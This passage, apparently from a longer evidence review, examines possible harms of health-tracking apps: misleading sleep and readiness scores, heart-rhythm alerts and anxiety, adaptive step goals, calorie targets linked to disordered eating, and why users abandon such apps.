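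The bad score had no detectable effect on sleep, anxiety or racing thoughts at bedtime. In the week after the email, people given the bad score reported sleeping an average of 463 minutes a night, eight minutes more than the week before. The other group's average rose by 13 minutes.

This is reassuring about a single bad score, but not about a bad score every morning. The experiment was also small, with complete data from only 46 people. On the night of the email, the group with bad scores was 1.8 points higher on racing thoughts, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

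The participants may not have been especially good sleepers either. They averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire of sleep problems. A score above 5 generally counts as poor sleep, according to *Preventing Sleep Disruption With Bright Light Therapy During Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer*, a trial that used the same questionnaire. Robson and colleagues excluded shift workers. An app designed around regular nights may be more likely to misjudge their sleep.

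People with insomnia may be more vulnerable. Robson and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Gavriloff and colleagues, who gave people with insomnia false feedback that seemed to come from a sleep tracker. Those who received negative feedback functioned worse during the day and felt sleepier and more tired than those who received positive feedback. A sleep score can therefore change how people feel even when it is unrelated to how they slept. The experiment doesn't separate the harm of negative feedback from the benefit of positive feedback.

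### Orthosomnia

Orthosomnia is an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep, often centred on a tracker's scores. Pham (2026) explains in *Orthosomnia* how this preoccupation could make sleep worse. People fall asleep partly by not trying to, so someone who monitors their sleep and works at improving it may become too alert to drop off. Worrying in bed about the next day's score could therefore cause a bad night.

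The idea of orthosomnia began with very little evidence. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* traces it to a study of three people, who were described as preoccupied with tracking their sleep and unrested during the day. Later researchers measured the tendency mostly with unvalidated questions or with a questionnaire based on what insomnia patients say about their sleep.

*Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* used that second method in a survey of 523 people. The researchers counted people as having orthosomnia if they owned a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, worried a lot about sleep and did not have severe general anxiety. Prevalence was 3.0% with the strictest cut-off for worry, 8.6% with the middle one and 14.0% with the most lenient. Only 176 participants regularly used a tracker, so these figures correspond to about 9%, 26% and 41% of regular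 users.

None of these figures shows how often trackers cause the problem, because someone who has slept badly for years, worries about it and buys a tracker for help would also meet the definition. The researchers found that people with orthosomnia had worse insomnia than other participants, but much of that difference follows from the definition, which requires symptoms of insomnia. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* reports that other studies have linked sleep wearables to better and longer sleep. Users report harm from orthosomnia, but the claim that trackers commonly cause it is still a hypothesis.

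### Readiness scores

Readiness and recovery scores are harder to check than step counts. Ruth can count her steps for a minute and compare the result with her watch, but she has no independent measure of readiness. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* notes that companies mostly keep secret how they weight each part of these scores, and that the scores have had little independent validation.

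According to *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, the scores depend heavily on heart-rate variability, which changes more from day to day than resting heart rate or sleep. Researchers disagree about how well it reflects how people feel. *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness* analysed 424 daily measurements over 14 days and found that higher variability went with less fatigue, less stress and better sleep, but not clearly with less soreness. *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* drew on five studies and found no significant link between a person's variability and their general stress or mood the day before.

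One possible reason is that many other things affect the reading. *Nutritional Strategies for Recovery–Adaptation Coupling After Exercise* lists posture, travel, alcohol, illness and heat among them, and advises against judging readiness from a single reading. The physical therapists whom Zucker interviewed for *Can Your Fitness Tracker Actually Predict an Injury?* (2026) similarly look at trends over weeks and compare them with how the patient feels. Zucker also reports that readiness scores do not predict injury in a straightforward way.

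Researchers have begun to test these scores with false feedback. In *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?*, Carnes (2026) had 19 recreational runners complete three 5-kilometre time trials. Before each trial, a fake device appeared to analyse the runner, then gave a good report on their recovery, a bad report or no report.

Finishing times were similar whether runners got a good report, a bad one or none, but the reports changed how runners saw themselves. They felt readier after a good report than after a bad one (76 compared with 67 on a line scale), and after the run they rated their own performance higher (86 compared with 74). Runners who got no report rated theirs at 76, close to the figure for a bad report, so the good report may have raised ratings more than the bad one lowered them. But the run without a report may have been a practice run, which would make that comparison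 less reliable.

The experiment covers single runs by 19 people, so it can't show how weeks of low scores affect mood, whereas Zahrt and colleagues' trial did show this for low step counts. It also doesn't address the opposite error, a falsely high score, which is hypothesised to encourage people to train when they are ill or injured. That harm may be limited by how little runners act on the data. In Carnes's survey of 210 runners, 47% regularly monitored their heart-rate variability, but only 20% of those said they adjusted their training because of it.

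### Heart alerts and anxiety

A wrong alert about the heart may be more frightening than a wrong readiness score. Some watches notify the wearer of an irregular pulse, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to a stroke. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports on a study in which researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 patients and asked them to get in touch if they received such an alert.

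Eighty-six people who did so qualified for the follow-up. Of the 76 whom the researchers assessed, 32 (42%) said the alert had made them anxious. Of the 59 who then sent in a heart tracing from the watch, 52 (88%) had a normal rhythm at that point. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so some of those 52 people's alerts may still have been correct. Doctors eventually diagnosed it in at least five people, for whom the worry may have been worthwhile. The study had no comparison group and does not show how long the anxiety lasted.

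*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared 16,320 matched patients who already had atrial fibrillation over 90 days. Wearable users had similar pulse rates to non-users but used more health care, particularly ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm. Anxiety about the readings could explain the difference, but wearable users may also have been more interested in treatment, and patients considering an ablation may be more likely to buy a watch. The extra care is not necessarily a harm, since some of these patients may have needed the procedure.

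Other patients find the devices helpful. Patients interviewed for *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* used their watches to confirm symptoms and identify triggers such as alcohol or stress. Those without symptoms valued alerts about episodes they would not have noticed.

*Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* followed patients whose doctors had prescribed a smartwatch to look for atrial fibrillation. Changes in anxiety did not differ between people who had owned a smartwatch before and people who had not. The researchers take this as a reason not to avoid prescribing watches to first-time users. But both groups wore a watch during the study, so the comparison can't show whether wearing one made people more anxious.

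### How a step goal adapts

Mismatched targets can ask too much or too little of people. A fixed goal of 10,000 steps is far above Ruth's usual 5,000, so some apps calculate a goal from what each user has recently done. (Calorie targets raise separate problems.)

Adams and colleagues used a simple rule. Every day, their system ranked the person's step counts for the last nine days from lowest to highest and took the sixth, which they call the 60th percentile. In their example, the nine counts were:

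1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, **5,890**, 6,402, 7,301, 10,103

The system rounded the sixth count up to the next multiple of 25, so the next day's goal was 5,900 steps. The following day, the newest count replaced the oldest and the system recalculated the goal.

The rule raises a goal faster than it lowers it. Suppose Ruth walks exactly 5,000 steps every day, so her goal is also 5,000, and then walks 10,000 a day on a week's walking holiday. Her goal stays at 5,000 for the first four days. Once four of her last nine days are at 10,000, the goal rises to 10,000 the next day. It stays there for her first six days back at work, when she is walking 5,000 again.

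Suppose instead that she catches flu and walks only 1,000 steps a day for a week. Her goal stays at 5,000 for the first six days, so she misses it each day. On the seventh day it drops to 1,000, and it stays there for the first four days after she recovers. Because the goal takes six bad days to fall but only four good days to rise, a five-day illness would not lower it at all. If she took her tracker off while she was ill, the system would skip those days and the goal would also stay at 5,000. Real step counts vary more than this, so the goal would usually change less abruptly.

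The rule also means people miss their goal more often than they reach it. Adams and colleagues expected participants to succeed on about 40% of days. They tried to make failure less discouraging by replying to a low step count with a plain confirmation and the next day's goal. An app that used the same rule but marked a missed goal with a red cross or a broken streak could feel more discouraging.

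### What trials of adaptive goals found

The rule goes back to *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (2013), in which people with adaptive goals walked 1,130 more steps a day than people with a fixed goal of 10,000. But only the adaptive group received immediate cash rewards, so it was unclear whether the goals or the rewards had helped.

In a 2017 trial, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 96 inactive, overweight adults to adaptive goals or a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day, and separately to immediate or delayed rewards, for four months. People with the fixed goal increased their steps more on average (by 2,630 a day compared with 2,149), though the difference could be due to chance. But their daily count fell by about 18 steps with each day that passed, compared with about 8 for people with adaptive goals. By the last day, the adaptive group was an estimated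 1,030 steps ahead.

The later trial followed 512 adults for a year and set goals in minutes of exercise. McEntee and colleagues report that people with adaptive goals were more likely to do at least some moderate or vigorous exercise on a given day than people with a fixed goal of 30 minutes. The advantage was larger in neighbourhoods less suited to walking, perhaps because a standard goal is harder to fit into daily life there.

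These trials support adaptive goals as a way to keep people active, but their main outcomes were steps and minutes of exercise, so they don't show whether people with adaptive goals felt less discouraged. Ruth may be pleased to have a goal she can reach, or she may feel that she can never finish because the goal rises whenever she does well.

Goals based on past activity may also suit some people better than others. The Dutch app used a gentler rule, setting the goal just below the user's median daily step count and keeping it between 2,000 and 8,000 steps. Among the least active users, those who let the algorithm choose their goal gained about 5,100 steps a week relative to matched users, while those who chose their own gained only about 400. In this group, self-chosen goals were higher (3,730 steps a day compared with 2,844), and the researchers suggest they were less realistic.

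Among the most active users, the pattern seemed to reverse. Those who got their goals from the algorithm, 7,061 steps on average, gained about 1,400 steps a week, while those who set their own lower goals, 5,700 on average, gained about 4,300. The researchers argue that the algorithm's goals may have been too demanding for this group. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and all of these users had chosen their goal-setting method.

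Some goals never come down. In the trial of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each later target was 500 steps above the 60th percentile of the woman's daily step counts over the past two weeks, up to a maximum of 10,000. If her percentile fell, she kept the previous week's target. This spares her from seeing her target lowered, but a woman who was ill for a month would keep a target set when she was well.

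*Increasing Physical Activity via Provider Support and Engagement*, a planned trial for people with multiple sclerosis, can raise a participant's weekly goal even when she misses it. The goal goes up by 3% if she reached it and by 2% if she managed at least 75% of it. Otherwise it stays the same. If someone with a goal equivalent to 4,000 steps a day steadily walked 3,200 (80%), her goal would rise four weeks in a row, to about 4,330. It would then stop rising because 3,200 is only 74% of 4,330, but it would not come down unless someone changed it by hand, even if her illness got worse.

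## Do calorie-tracking apps contribute to disordered eating?

A calorie target that is too low can make people ill if they meet it. Calorie-tracking apps such as MyFitnessPal let users record what they eat and compare the total with a daily target. The app typically calculates this target from the user's height, weight, age and goal (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

### How a goal weight becomes a calorie target

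If an app lets users choose a goal weight and a deadline, it can estimate how many calories the person uses in a day and subtract the daily shortfall needed to reach the goal in time. Suppose it assumes that losing a kilogram takes a total shortfall of 7,700 kilocalories (kcal, the unit most people call calories). The formula is then:

daily target = estimated daily need − (kilograms to lose × 7,700 ÷ days available)

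If Ruth's estimated need is 1,900 kcal a day and she asks to lose 10 kg in 30 days, the result is:

1,900 − (10 × 7,700 ÷ 30) ≈ −670 kcal a day

The formula gives this impossible answer because it doesn't account for how much food a person needs to stay healthy. A similar calculation may explain the complaint on X about a target of minus 700 calories. With a later deadline, the result can be positive but still far too low to be safe, so an app needs a lower limit that applies whatever deadline the user enters. If a goal would break that limit, the app can set a later deadline or refuse the goal.

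A single minimum calorie limit can't make every target safe, because a limit that is high enough for one person may be much too low for someone who is taller, breastfeeding or training hard. The limit also doesn't stop users from setting an unsafe goal weight. *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps* (Honary, Bell et al., 2019) cites research on 18,601 women who used a weight-loss app, about 7% of whom had set a goal weight below the healthy range. Such a user could stay above the app's minimum every day and still move towards a dangerous weight.

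In the two studies mentioned earlier, people simply followed an app's calorie limit, and only some noticed that such apps often ignore individual needs, according to *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*. Some apps warn users who record very little food, but *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people commonly got around such safeguards or found the warnings motivating.

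### What users report

Disordered eating covers harmful thoughts and behaviours around food and weight, such as rigid rules about eating, binge eating, and exercising compulsively to make up for a meal. It is a broader category than eating disorders, which are diagnosed illnesses such as anorexia or bulimia, and it can come before them.

Levinson, Fewell and Brosof surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder for *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (2017). About 75% had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. (Moody and colleagues give the 73% figure as 83%, which doesn't match the 2017 paper's abstract.) Users who thought the app had contributed more tended to have worse symptoms.

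These answers are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but the survey included only people who had become ill, so it can't show what share of all users an app harms. It also can't show whether the same people would have counted calories without an app. Moody and colleagues note that calorie counting is already common in eating disorders.

Interviews give a better idea of how an app might do harm. For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) interviewed 24 college women who had an eating disorder or were at risk of one. They said the apps triggered or worsened their symptoms by focusing heavily on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback.

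For *A mixed-methods longitudinal examination of weight-related self-monitoring*, Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 young adults who had used apps to track their food, activity or weight. Some described a cycle of keeping to a low calorie limit, becoming very hungry, eating more than the limit and feeling guilty. One woman said that once she had gone over, she felt she had failed and might as well let go completely. In this account, a limit that is too low can lead to binge eating as well as to eating too little.

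Honary and colleagues surveyed 95 people aged 18 to 25, and almost half reported negative experiences with healthy-eating or fitness apps. The researchers then held two workshops with eight young women. Each woman invented an app user and discussed how that person would feel and behave after falling behind. This made a sensitive subject easier to talk about, but it means some of the material describes what participants imagined rather than experienced. Concerns across the study included guilt, isolation caused by food and exercise rules, fear of the app's response to a missed target, and feeling controlled by the app.

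Even a routine reminder can have some of this effect. One user told the Jamaica Gleaner that she enjoyed earning a badge for a streak of logged meals, but that a notification about a lunch she hadn't entered felt "like it was scolding me".

### What surveys find

People who use tracking apps tend to have more symptoms of disordered eating than people who don't. Simpson and Mazzeo (2017), in *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology*, surveyed 493 college students and found that those who tracked calories worried more about eating and tried harder to restrict it. But when the researchers adjusted for gender and recent bingeing and purging, only fitness tracking was still linked to overall symptoms.

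*My fitness pal usage in men* (2019) found a larger difference in a survey of 122 men, recruited mainly through fitness websites. MyFitnessPal users scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than non-users, which is usually considered a large difference.

Moody and colleagues reviewed 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Seven of the eight one-time surveys that measured disordered eating overall found more of it among people who used trackers; the exception was a survey of 72 college athletes. According to SBS, another review, *The link between the use of diet and fitness monitoring apps* (2024), associated diet apps mainly with restricting food and being preoccupied with it, and fitness apps with compulsive exercise.

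Part of the link arises because many of the questionnaires measure dietary restraint, which means trying to limit what one eats. Someone who starts tracking to lose weight will score higher on restraint whether or not the app does any harm. This doesn't explain the higher rates of binge eating that some surveys have found among app users, but other surveys found no difference.

### What happens when researchers assign people to track

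Experiments have mostly found no harm. *Self-monitoring has no adverse effect on disordered eating in adults seeking treatment* (Jospe, Brown and colleagues, 2018) analysed a trial with 250 overweight or obese adults in New Zealand who wanted to lose weight. The researchers gave everyone diet and exercise advice and randomly assigned them to use MyFitnessPal, weigh themselves daily, attend monthly appointments, record their hunger or do no extra monitoring. The table compares the MyFitnessPal group with the group that did no extra monitoring. Scores run from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms, and the last column adjusts for differences between the groups at the start.

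| Measure | No extra monitoring, start → 12 months | MyFitnessPal, start → 12 months | Adjusted difference at 12 months (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.97 → 1.88 | 2.15 → 2.04 | −0.03 (−0.40 to 0.34) |
| Dietary restraint | 0.88 → 1.49 | 1.21 → 1.47 | −0.24 (−0.85 to 0.37) |
| Concern about eating | 0.74 → 0.71 | 1.05 → 1.12 | +0.23 (−0.13 to 0.59) |
| Concern about body shape | 2.91 → 2.55 | 3.06 → 2.73 | +0.01 (−0.49 to 0.50) |
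| Concern about weight | 2.46 → 2.02 | 2.42 → 2.09 | +0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) |

Dietary restraint rose in both groups, but more among people without the app. This supports the idea that dieting itself raises restraint scores. Binge eating didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The trial is less reassuring than its title suggests, because only 36 people in the MyFitnessPal group and 35 in the comparison group completed the final questionnaire. Those who left may have included people upset by tracking. Moody and colleagues also note that many participants did not follow their assigned method closely, so the trial partly tested the effect of being told to track rather than tracking itself.

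Researchers at the University of Michigan assigned some of 200 undergraduate women to use MyFitnessPal for a month. They had predicted that tracking would increase the risk of eating disorders, according to Veeva's *Tracking Our Lives Study*, a copy of the trial's registration. But the groups did not differ significantly in overall eating disorder symptoms, fasting, binge eating, compulsive exercise, anxiety, depression or body image. Moody and colleagues judged this the only controlled experiment they assessed that was large enough to detect a difference.

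*Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition* (2025), a later meta-analysis of studies in young people, counts the Michigan trial among those in which eating symptoms improved while anxiety and depression got worse. The trial found no significant effect on any of these outcomes, so that pattern may be due to chance.

A third trial assigned women to wear a Fitbit for ten days and also found no increase in disordered eating, but it tested activity tracking rather than calorie tracking. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes* (2025), an analysis of a 12-month trial, concluded that recording one's weight did not contribute to disordered eating when reminders were limited and unobtrusive. This finding may not apply to calorie tracking, which requires people to think about a number every time they eat.

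*Mobile Food Tracking Apps* (2024) followed women while they used food-tracking apps. Their overall risk of disordered eating rose towards the end, and their depressive symptoms rose just after they stopped tracking. But they ate in response to emotions less often, and how much they restricted their eating did not change. The study was small and used a Russian version of a questionnaire that had not been properly validated.

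### Do people at risk choose the apps?

Surveys and experiments could disagree because people who already worry about their weight are more likely to download a calorie tracker. Surveys would then find more symptoms of disordered eating among users than non-users even if the apps had no effect. Experiments remove this difference by randomly assigning people to use an app or not.

There is some evidence that people start tracking calories because they want to lose weight. Slama, Halioua and Claussen (2026), in *Calorie tracking and energy balance*, surveyed 5,902 followers of three German-speaking fitness influencers. People who said they were eating fewer calories than they burned were far more likely to track all their calories than those who said they were eating about as many as they burned. Trackers also had a stronger desire to be thin, and reported more distress about missed training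 and more disruption to their social lives. However, the survey can't show whether the desire to lose weight came before the tracking.

In a 12-week weight-loss trial that Moody and colleagues describe, people whose binge eating was more severe before treatment tracked their food and weight more often. However, Hahn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which disordered eating did not consistently predict whether people later used tracking apps.

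Studies that follow people over time can show whether symptoms rise after app use. The abstract of one such study, *Using apps to self-monitor diet and physical activity* (2022), indicates that the researchers measured app use and symptoms at the same time, in early adulthood. The data from adolescence were about attempts to control weight or build muscle. Moody and colleagues, however, describe the study as showing that app use in adolescence came before disordered eating in early adulthood.

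Hahn and colleagues' 2024 study is a better test. They asked 138 young adults about their app use in 2018 and their eating in 2018 and 2022. The type of app people used did not predict a change in symptoms, though only 17 people used a diet-focused app. After adjustment for behaviour in 2018, people who had used any tracking app to manage their weight reported, on average, 0.89 more of nine harmful weight-control behaviours in 2022 than people who had not.

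This result could be due to chance. The study tested six aspects of app use against four outcomes, and one of the 24 comparisons was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Also, people who want to lose weight may develop more symptoms over four years whether or not they use an app.

Calorie tracking may contribute to disordered eating in some people and result from it in others. In Hahn and colleagues' interviews, some participants said that tracking came first and contributed to their disordered eating. Others said the disordered eating came first, and of these, some said tracking made it worse and some said it made no difference. One woman used her app to reassure herself that she wasn't overeating. A person could also start tracking because they worry about their weight and then find that the app makes them worry more.

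### Who do the trials leave out?

The Michigan trial excluded women who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, had scored high on a test of risk or had tracked their diet in the past year, according to *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which used data from the same trial. There are good ethical reasons for these exclusions, but they mean the trial tested the app on women who seemed to be at low risk and had shown no recent interest in tracking. *Participant food tracking in psychiatric ketogenic metabolic therapy* (2026) also notes that the lack of harm may reflect who took part. A month is also too short to detect a problem that develops over a year.

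These objections apply less to the New Zealand trial, which lasted a year. More than half of the people who completed it had reported binge eating at the start. But the participants were in their forties on average and were receiving professional advice. Most eating disorders develop in adolescence or early adulthood, and many young people use these apps without supervision.

Neither trial provides much evidence about adolescents. Calorie counters are common in the apps available to them. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* (2026) cites a review in which 20 of 28 nutrition apps had one. Moody and colleagues discuss a survey of 321 British pupils, which found that feeling obliged to track was linked to compulsive exercise, but monitoring exercise was not in itself. The survey did not test calorie tracking.

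Researchers could randomly assign some existing users to take a break from tracking, with clinical support, and compare their symptoms with those of users who carried on. This would avoid asking anyone at risk to start counting calories.

### Could the harm be limited to some users?

As with leaderboards, an average can hide harm to some users. If tracking made 30% of users a full point worse on the scale in the New Zealand trial and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.30 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial therefore makes a large average harm unlikely but can't rule out serious harm to some users.

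Interviews with young women whom researchers asked to use MyFitnessPal for a month give some support to this idea. According to the systematic search and review, almost half reported guilt and worry or felt more self-conscious about their food choices, weight or shape. Participants also reported feeling better, physically and emotionally, on days when they stayed within the recommended calories. Some users may therefore judge a day's success partly by whether they met the app's target, which would make a badly chosen target more harmful.

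People's reasons for tracking might help to identify who is at risk. In a survey of 1,357 people described by Moody and colleagues, those who used calorie trackers to change their weight or shape had considerably more symptoms of disordered eating than those who used them for health. But the motive itself may cause the symptoms, and the app may make little difference.

How people respond to a limit may matter too. *Eating Disorders In weight-related Therapy (EDIT) Collaboration*, which describes a project on eating disorders and weight-management programmes, explains that dietary restraint comes before binge eating in some people but helps others manage their health. This may be because some people restrict flexibly while others follow all-or-nothing rules. If so, a display that marks one calorie over the target as a failure could be riskier than one that shows a range, though this is a hypothesis.

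Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to predict who will react badly. In an eight-week study of 68 college women who used MyFitnessPal, more frequent tracking at one point in the day was followed by stronger intentions to restrict food later that day, but not the next day. Moody and colleagues report that these links were no stronger in women who began with more symptoms, more perfectionism or a greater tendency to dwell on food. However, according to the 2026 paper on food tracking in psychiatric treatment, a tendency to dwell on things did make a difference to concerns about weight and shape in what appears to be the same study.

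Users' own judgements can also be hard to interpret. *Desire to Be Underweight* (2017) found 13 people on a weight-loss app's forum who had written about how the app affected their disordered eating. Eight said it helped, four said it made things worse and one said both. Most of those who said it helped had struggled with binge eating, so tracking may have given them a sense of control. But all 13 had set goal weights in the underweight range. An app that helped someone binge less could also have helped them towards a dangerously low weight.

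## Why do people stop using these apps, and when is stopping a harm?

Two of the young women in Honary and colleagues' survey stopped using their healthy-eating or fitness apps because of an eating disorder, and one called her app "toxic". Stopping probably helped them, but in usage figures they would look the same as someone who deleted a step counter and gave up walking.

### How many people stop?

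Most people who start using a health app stop within months. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies with 525,824 participants, who used apps for exercise, diet, alcohol, smoking or mental health in ordinary life rather than in a trial. In the typical study, about 70% of users had stopped within 100 days.

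Users quit fastest at the start. In two studies half the users left within days, while in another half had left after about 240 days. Three studies of exercise apps reported that 54% to 75% of users stopped, and the one study of a diet app reported 86%. The studies lasted for different lengths of time, so these figures don't show that diet apps lose people faster.

The studies also defined stopping differently. One counted people as having stopped after one week without use, another after two weeks and a third after four. Under the first definition, Ruth would have stopped using her app if she had left her phone at home during a week's holiday. The newest study in the review dates from 2022, and the review excluded research on wearables, which can keep recording when the wearer never opens the app.

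Much of the quitting has little to do with health. Kidman and colleagues cite industry data in which 69% of fitness-app users left within 90 days, compared with 52% for all apps. On those figures, most people who quit a fitness app might have quit any app.

Trials can show whether being given an app makes people more likely to leave a study. *Patient motivation as a predictor of digital health intervention effects*, a 2024 review of cancer trials, found that patients with an app were 1.66 times as likely to drop out as those in control groups, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.01 to 2.71. In Lee and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the people who received no prompts withdrew most often, perhaps because they had signed up expecting messages. *Use and appreciation of combined computer- and mobile-based physical activity interventions* found that between 33% and 58% of participants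 left the different versions of an exercise programme for people over 50. In the two versions that used a step-counting app, technical problems with the app were the main complaint among people who blamed the programme for their leaving.

### Habit, nuisance or giving up

Suppose Ruth stops opening her fitness app in March. She may now walk 7,000 steps a day out of habit and no longer need the count, in which case the app has served its purpose. She may have deleted it because the reminders annoyed her, but kept walking. The company loses a user in that case, but Ruth is worse off only if the app was still helping her. Or she may have decided she was hopeless at exercise and stopped walking too. Only this last case is clearly a harm, and the company's usage data could look the same in all three.

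Six of the studies in Kidman and colleagues' review examined why people left, and together they reported 22 reasons. Some users had reached their goal or no longer needed to track anything. Others had lost motivation, become bored or grown tired of entering data. Only one study reported annoying notifications as a reason. Some people had downloaded several apps to try and kept only the best, which does little or no harm. One of the six studies, *User Engagement and Abandonment of mHealth* (Mustafa, Ali and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 209 users and reported both success and fading motivation as reasons for leaving.

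In Honary and colleagues' survey, 32 young people had stopped using an app, mainly because it took too much time or because they lacked motivation, which some attributed to laziness or a lack of discipline. Men were more likely to say they had met their goals. Answers like "laziness" are hard to classify because people who were discouraged by an app may well blame themselves.

People often stop using an app for more than one reason. In *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study*, seventeen patients who dropped out of a study of a psychiatric support app gave an average of 2.8 reasons each. Three found the push messages annoying, while four had not noticed them. One fixed schedule of messages is unlikely to suit both groups, which is a reason to personalise reminders.

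Researchers would have to follow people after they leave an app to find out how many give up the healthy behaviour. A phone can keep counting Ruth's steps after she deletes the app. Kidman and colleagues' review covers how long people used their apps and why they left, but not how active they were afterwards. Staying is not always good either, as the injured runner who kept up his Strava streak shows.

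### What users complain about

Sheen and colleagues used posts on X to look more closely at the frustration that can come before quitting. They chose the five highest-earning fitness apps, as of March 2022, that worked in English and needed no extra equipment. Using a word list, they classed 13,799 of the 58,881 posts they collected as negative, including 8,464 about MyFitnessPal, 2,902 about WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and 2,264 about Strava. The other two apps, FitCoach and Muscle Booster, had 169 between them.

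The researchers then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to appear together. They tried models with 5 to 40 topics and chose ten. After reading 20 typical posts from each topic, they dropped four. Three of these contained automated posts or repeated material from elsewhere, and the fourth contained posts from the apps' support teams. They merged two of the remaining six, which left five themes, although the paper's abstract gives the number as six.

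One theme is the habit of describing food and exercise in numbers. Another is algorithms too simple for real life, such as those that set an impossible calorie target or have no entry for breastfeeding. A third is lost data. One runner's phone died at the end of a personal-best half-marathon, and the runner wrote that the missing record "Shouldn't matter… (but does)". A further theme is who is responsible for people's weight, and many of the posts on this theme defended the apps.

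The fourth theme, the emotional effects of logging, is the most relevant to why people might stop. Besides the shame over a takeaway pizza, it includes users' irritation at reminders to log meals and at a sugar warning after logging a banana. Some people gave up, at least for a while. One worked hard at diet and exercise for a day, saw no difference and went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar. Others tried harder but felt bad, like the user who logged a large lunch, felt "miserably stuffed" and planned a trip to the gym.

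The user who lost a food-logging streak three days short of 100 had logged food on about 97 of 98 days, or 99%. A streak counter records only the current unbroken run, so a missed day erases more from the count the longer someone has kept going. A person who then sees no point in continuing may be giving up just after doing very well.

These harms are self-reported. Negative posts made up 23% of the total, but that is not a rate of harm, because many were jokes and the word list could mistake good news for bad. Sheen and colleagues note that it may treat "loss" as negative, though users of weight-loss apps usually mean it as good news. Two of the ten topics consisted of automated posts announcing how much weight someone had lost. The researchers based their themes on 120 posts, 20 from each of the six topics they kept, or about 0.9% of the negative posts. The software chose typical posts,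 so they could have missed a rare but serious harm. They also did not follow users to see who actually quit.

Comparison with other users is not one of the five themes. This is only weak evidence that comparison does little harm, because 61% of the posts were about a calorie counter and just 16% were about Strava, where users can see one another's workouts. People who feel slow compared with their friends may also not want to say so publicly.

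### Does measuring an activity make it less enjoyable?

A company can remove reminders and streaks from a tracking app, but measurement is the app's purpose. In six experiments reported in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin of Duke University found that measuring an activity such as walking or reading led people to do more of it but could make them enjoy it less. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, measurement draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel more like work. Etkin also found that measurement can make people less happy and less inclined to continue.

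Live Science describes an experiment in which 100 students could have a pedometer and check it only if they wanted to. About 71% checked it regularly. They reported walking further than the other students but enjoying it less, and they felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day. Letting students choose is closer to real life than telling them to track themselves, but it gives weaker evidence about cause, because those who chose to check may have differed from those who didn't. The experiments in which Etkin decided who was measured avoid that problem, and they show that measurement can harm people by making an activity less enjoyable.

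*Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that people also did less of the activity once the tracking stopped. If Ruth used to walk for pleasure and an app turned walking into a score, she might walk less after deleting it than she did before she installed it. This is a hypothesis about long-term users, because the experiments that Live Science describes involved a day of walking and eight minutes of reading, which is too short to show what happens after a year.

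Later research is mixed. *Living by the numbers* reports two online experiments with 331 people, one on fitness and the other on reducing a carbon footprint. Numbers about their own behaviour made people expect to feel more motivated. These experiments weren't a replication of Etkin's work, because expecting to be motivated is different from enjoying a walk. Etkin also found that measurement made people do more. In Zahrt and colleagues' trial, people reported better mental health after four weeks of accurate step counts, but the trial had no comparison group without step counts.

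How much tracking reduces enjoyment may depend on why someone exercises. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) used surveys, experiments and web data, with a total sample of 8,101, and found that people preferred to measure behaviours they considered important and within their control. A person who walks to lower her blood pressure may have less enjoyment to lose than one who walks to look at the trees. None of these later studies tested whether using a fitness app for months makes exercise less enjoyable.

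### Prompts that wear out

An app can stop being useful while people still have it on their phones. The best evidence comes from HeartSteps, a research app that suggests short bursts of activity suited to the moment. Researchers tested its first version in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether the app sends a prompt at each opportunity instead of assigning each person to one group for the whole study.

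The trial lasted 42 days, and the main data come from 37 inactive adults. The app could send a suggestion at five moments a day, from the morning commute to after dinner. Each time, it had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a break from sitting and a 40% chance of sending nothing. This gave 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 occasions. The researchers compared people's steps in the 30 minutes after each occasion, with and without a suggestion. On randomly chosen evenings, the app also asked people to plan some activity for the next day.

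*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the walking suggestions no longer had a detectable effect by day 29. Bad weather or a busy month is unlikely to explain this, because the study compared prompted with unprompted moments and either would have affected both. But the study had only 37 people, so a small effect could have remained undetected.

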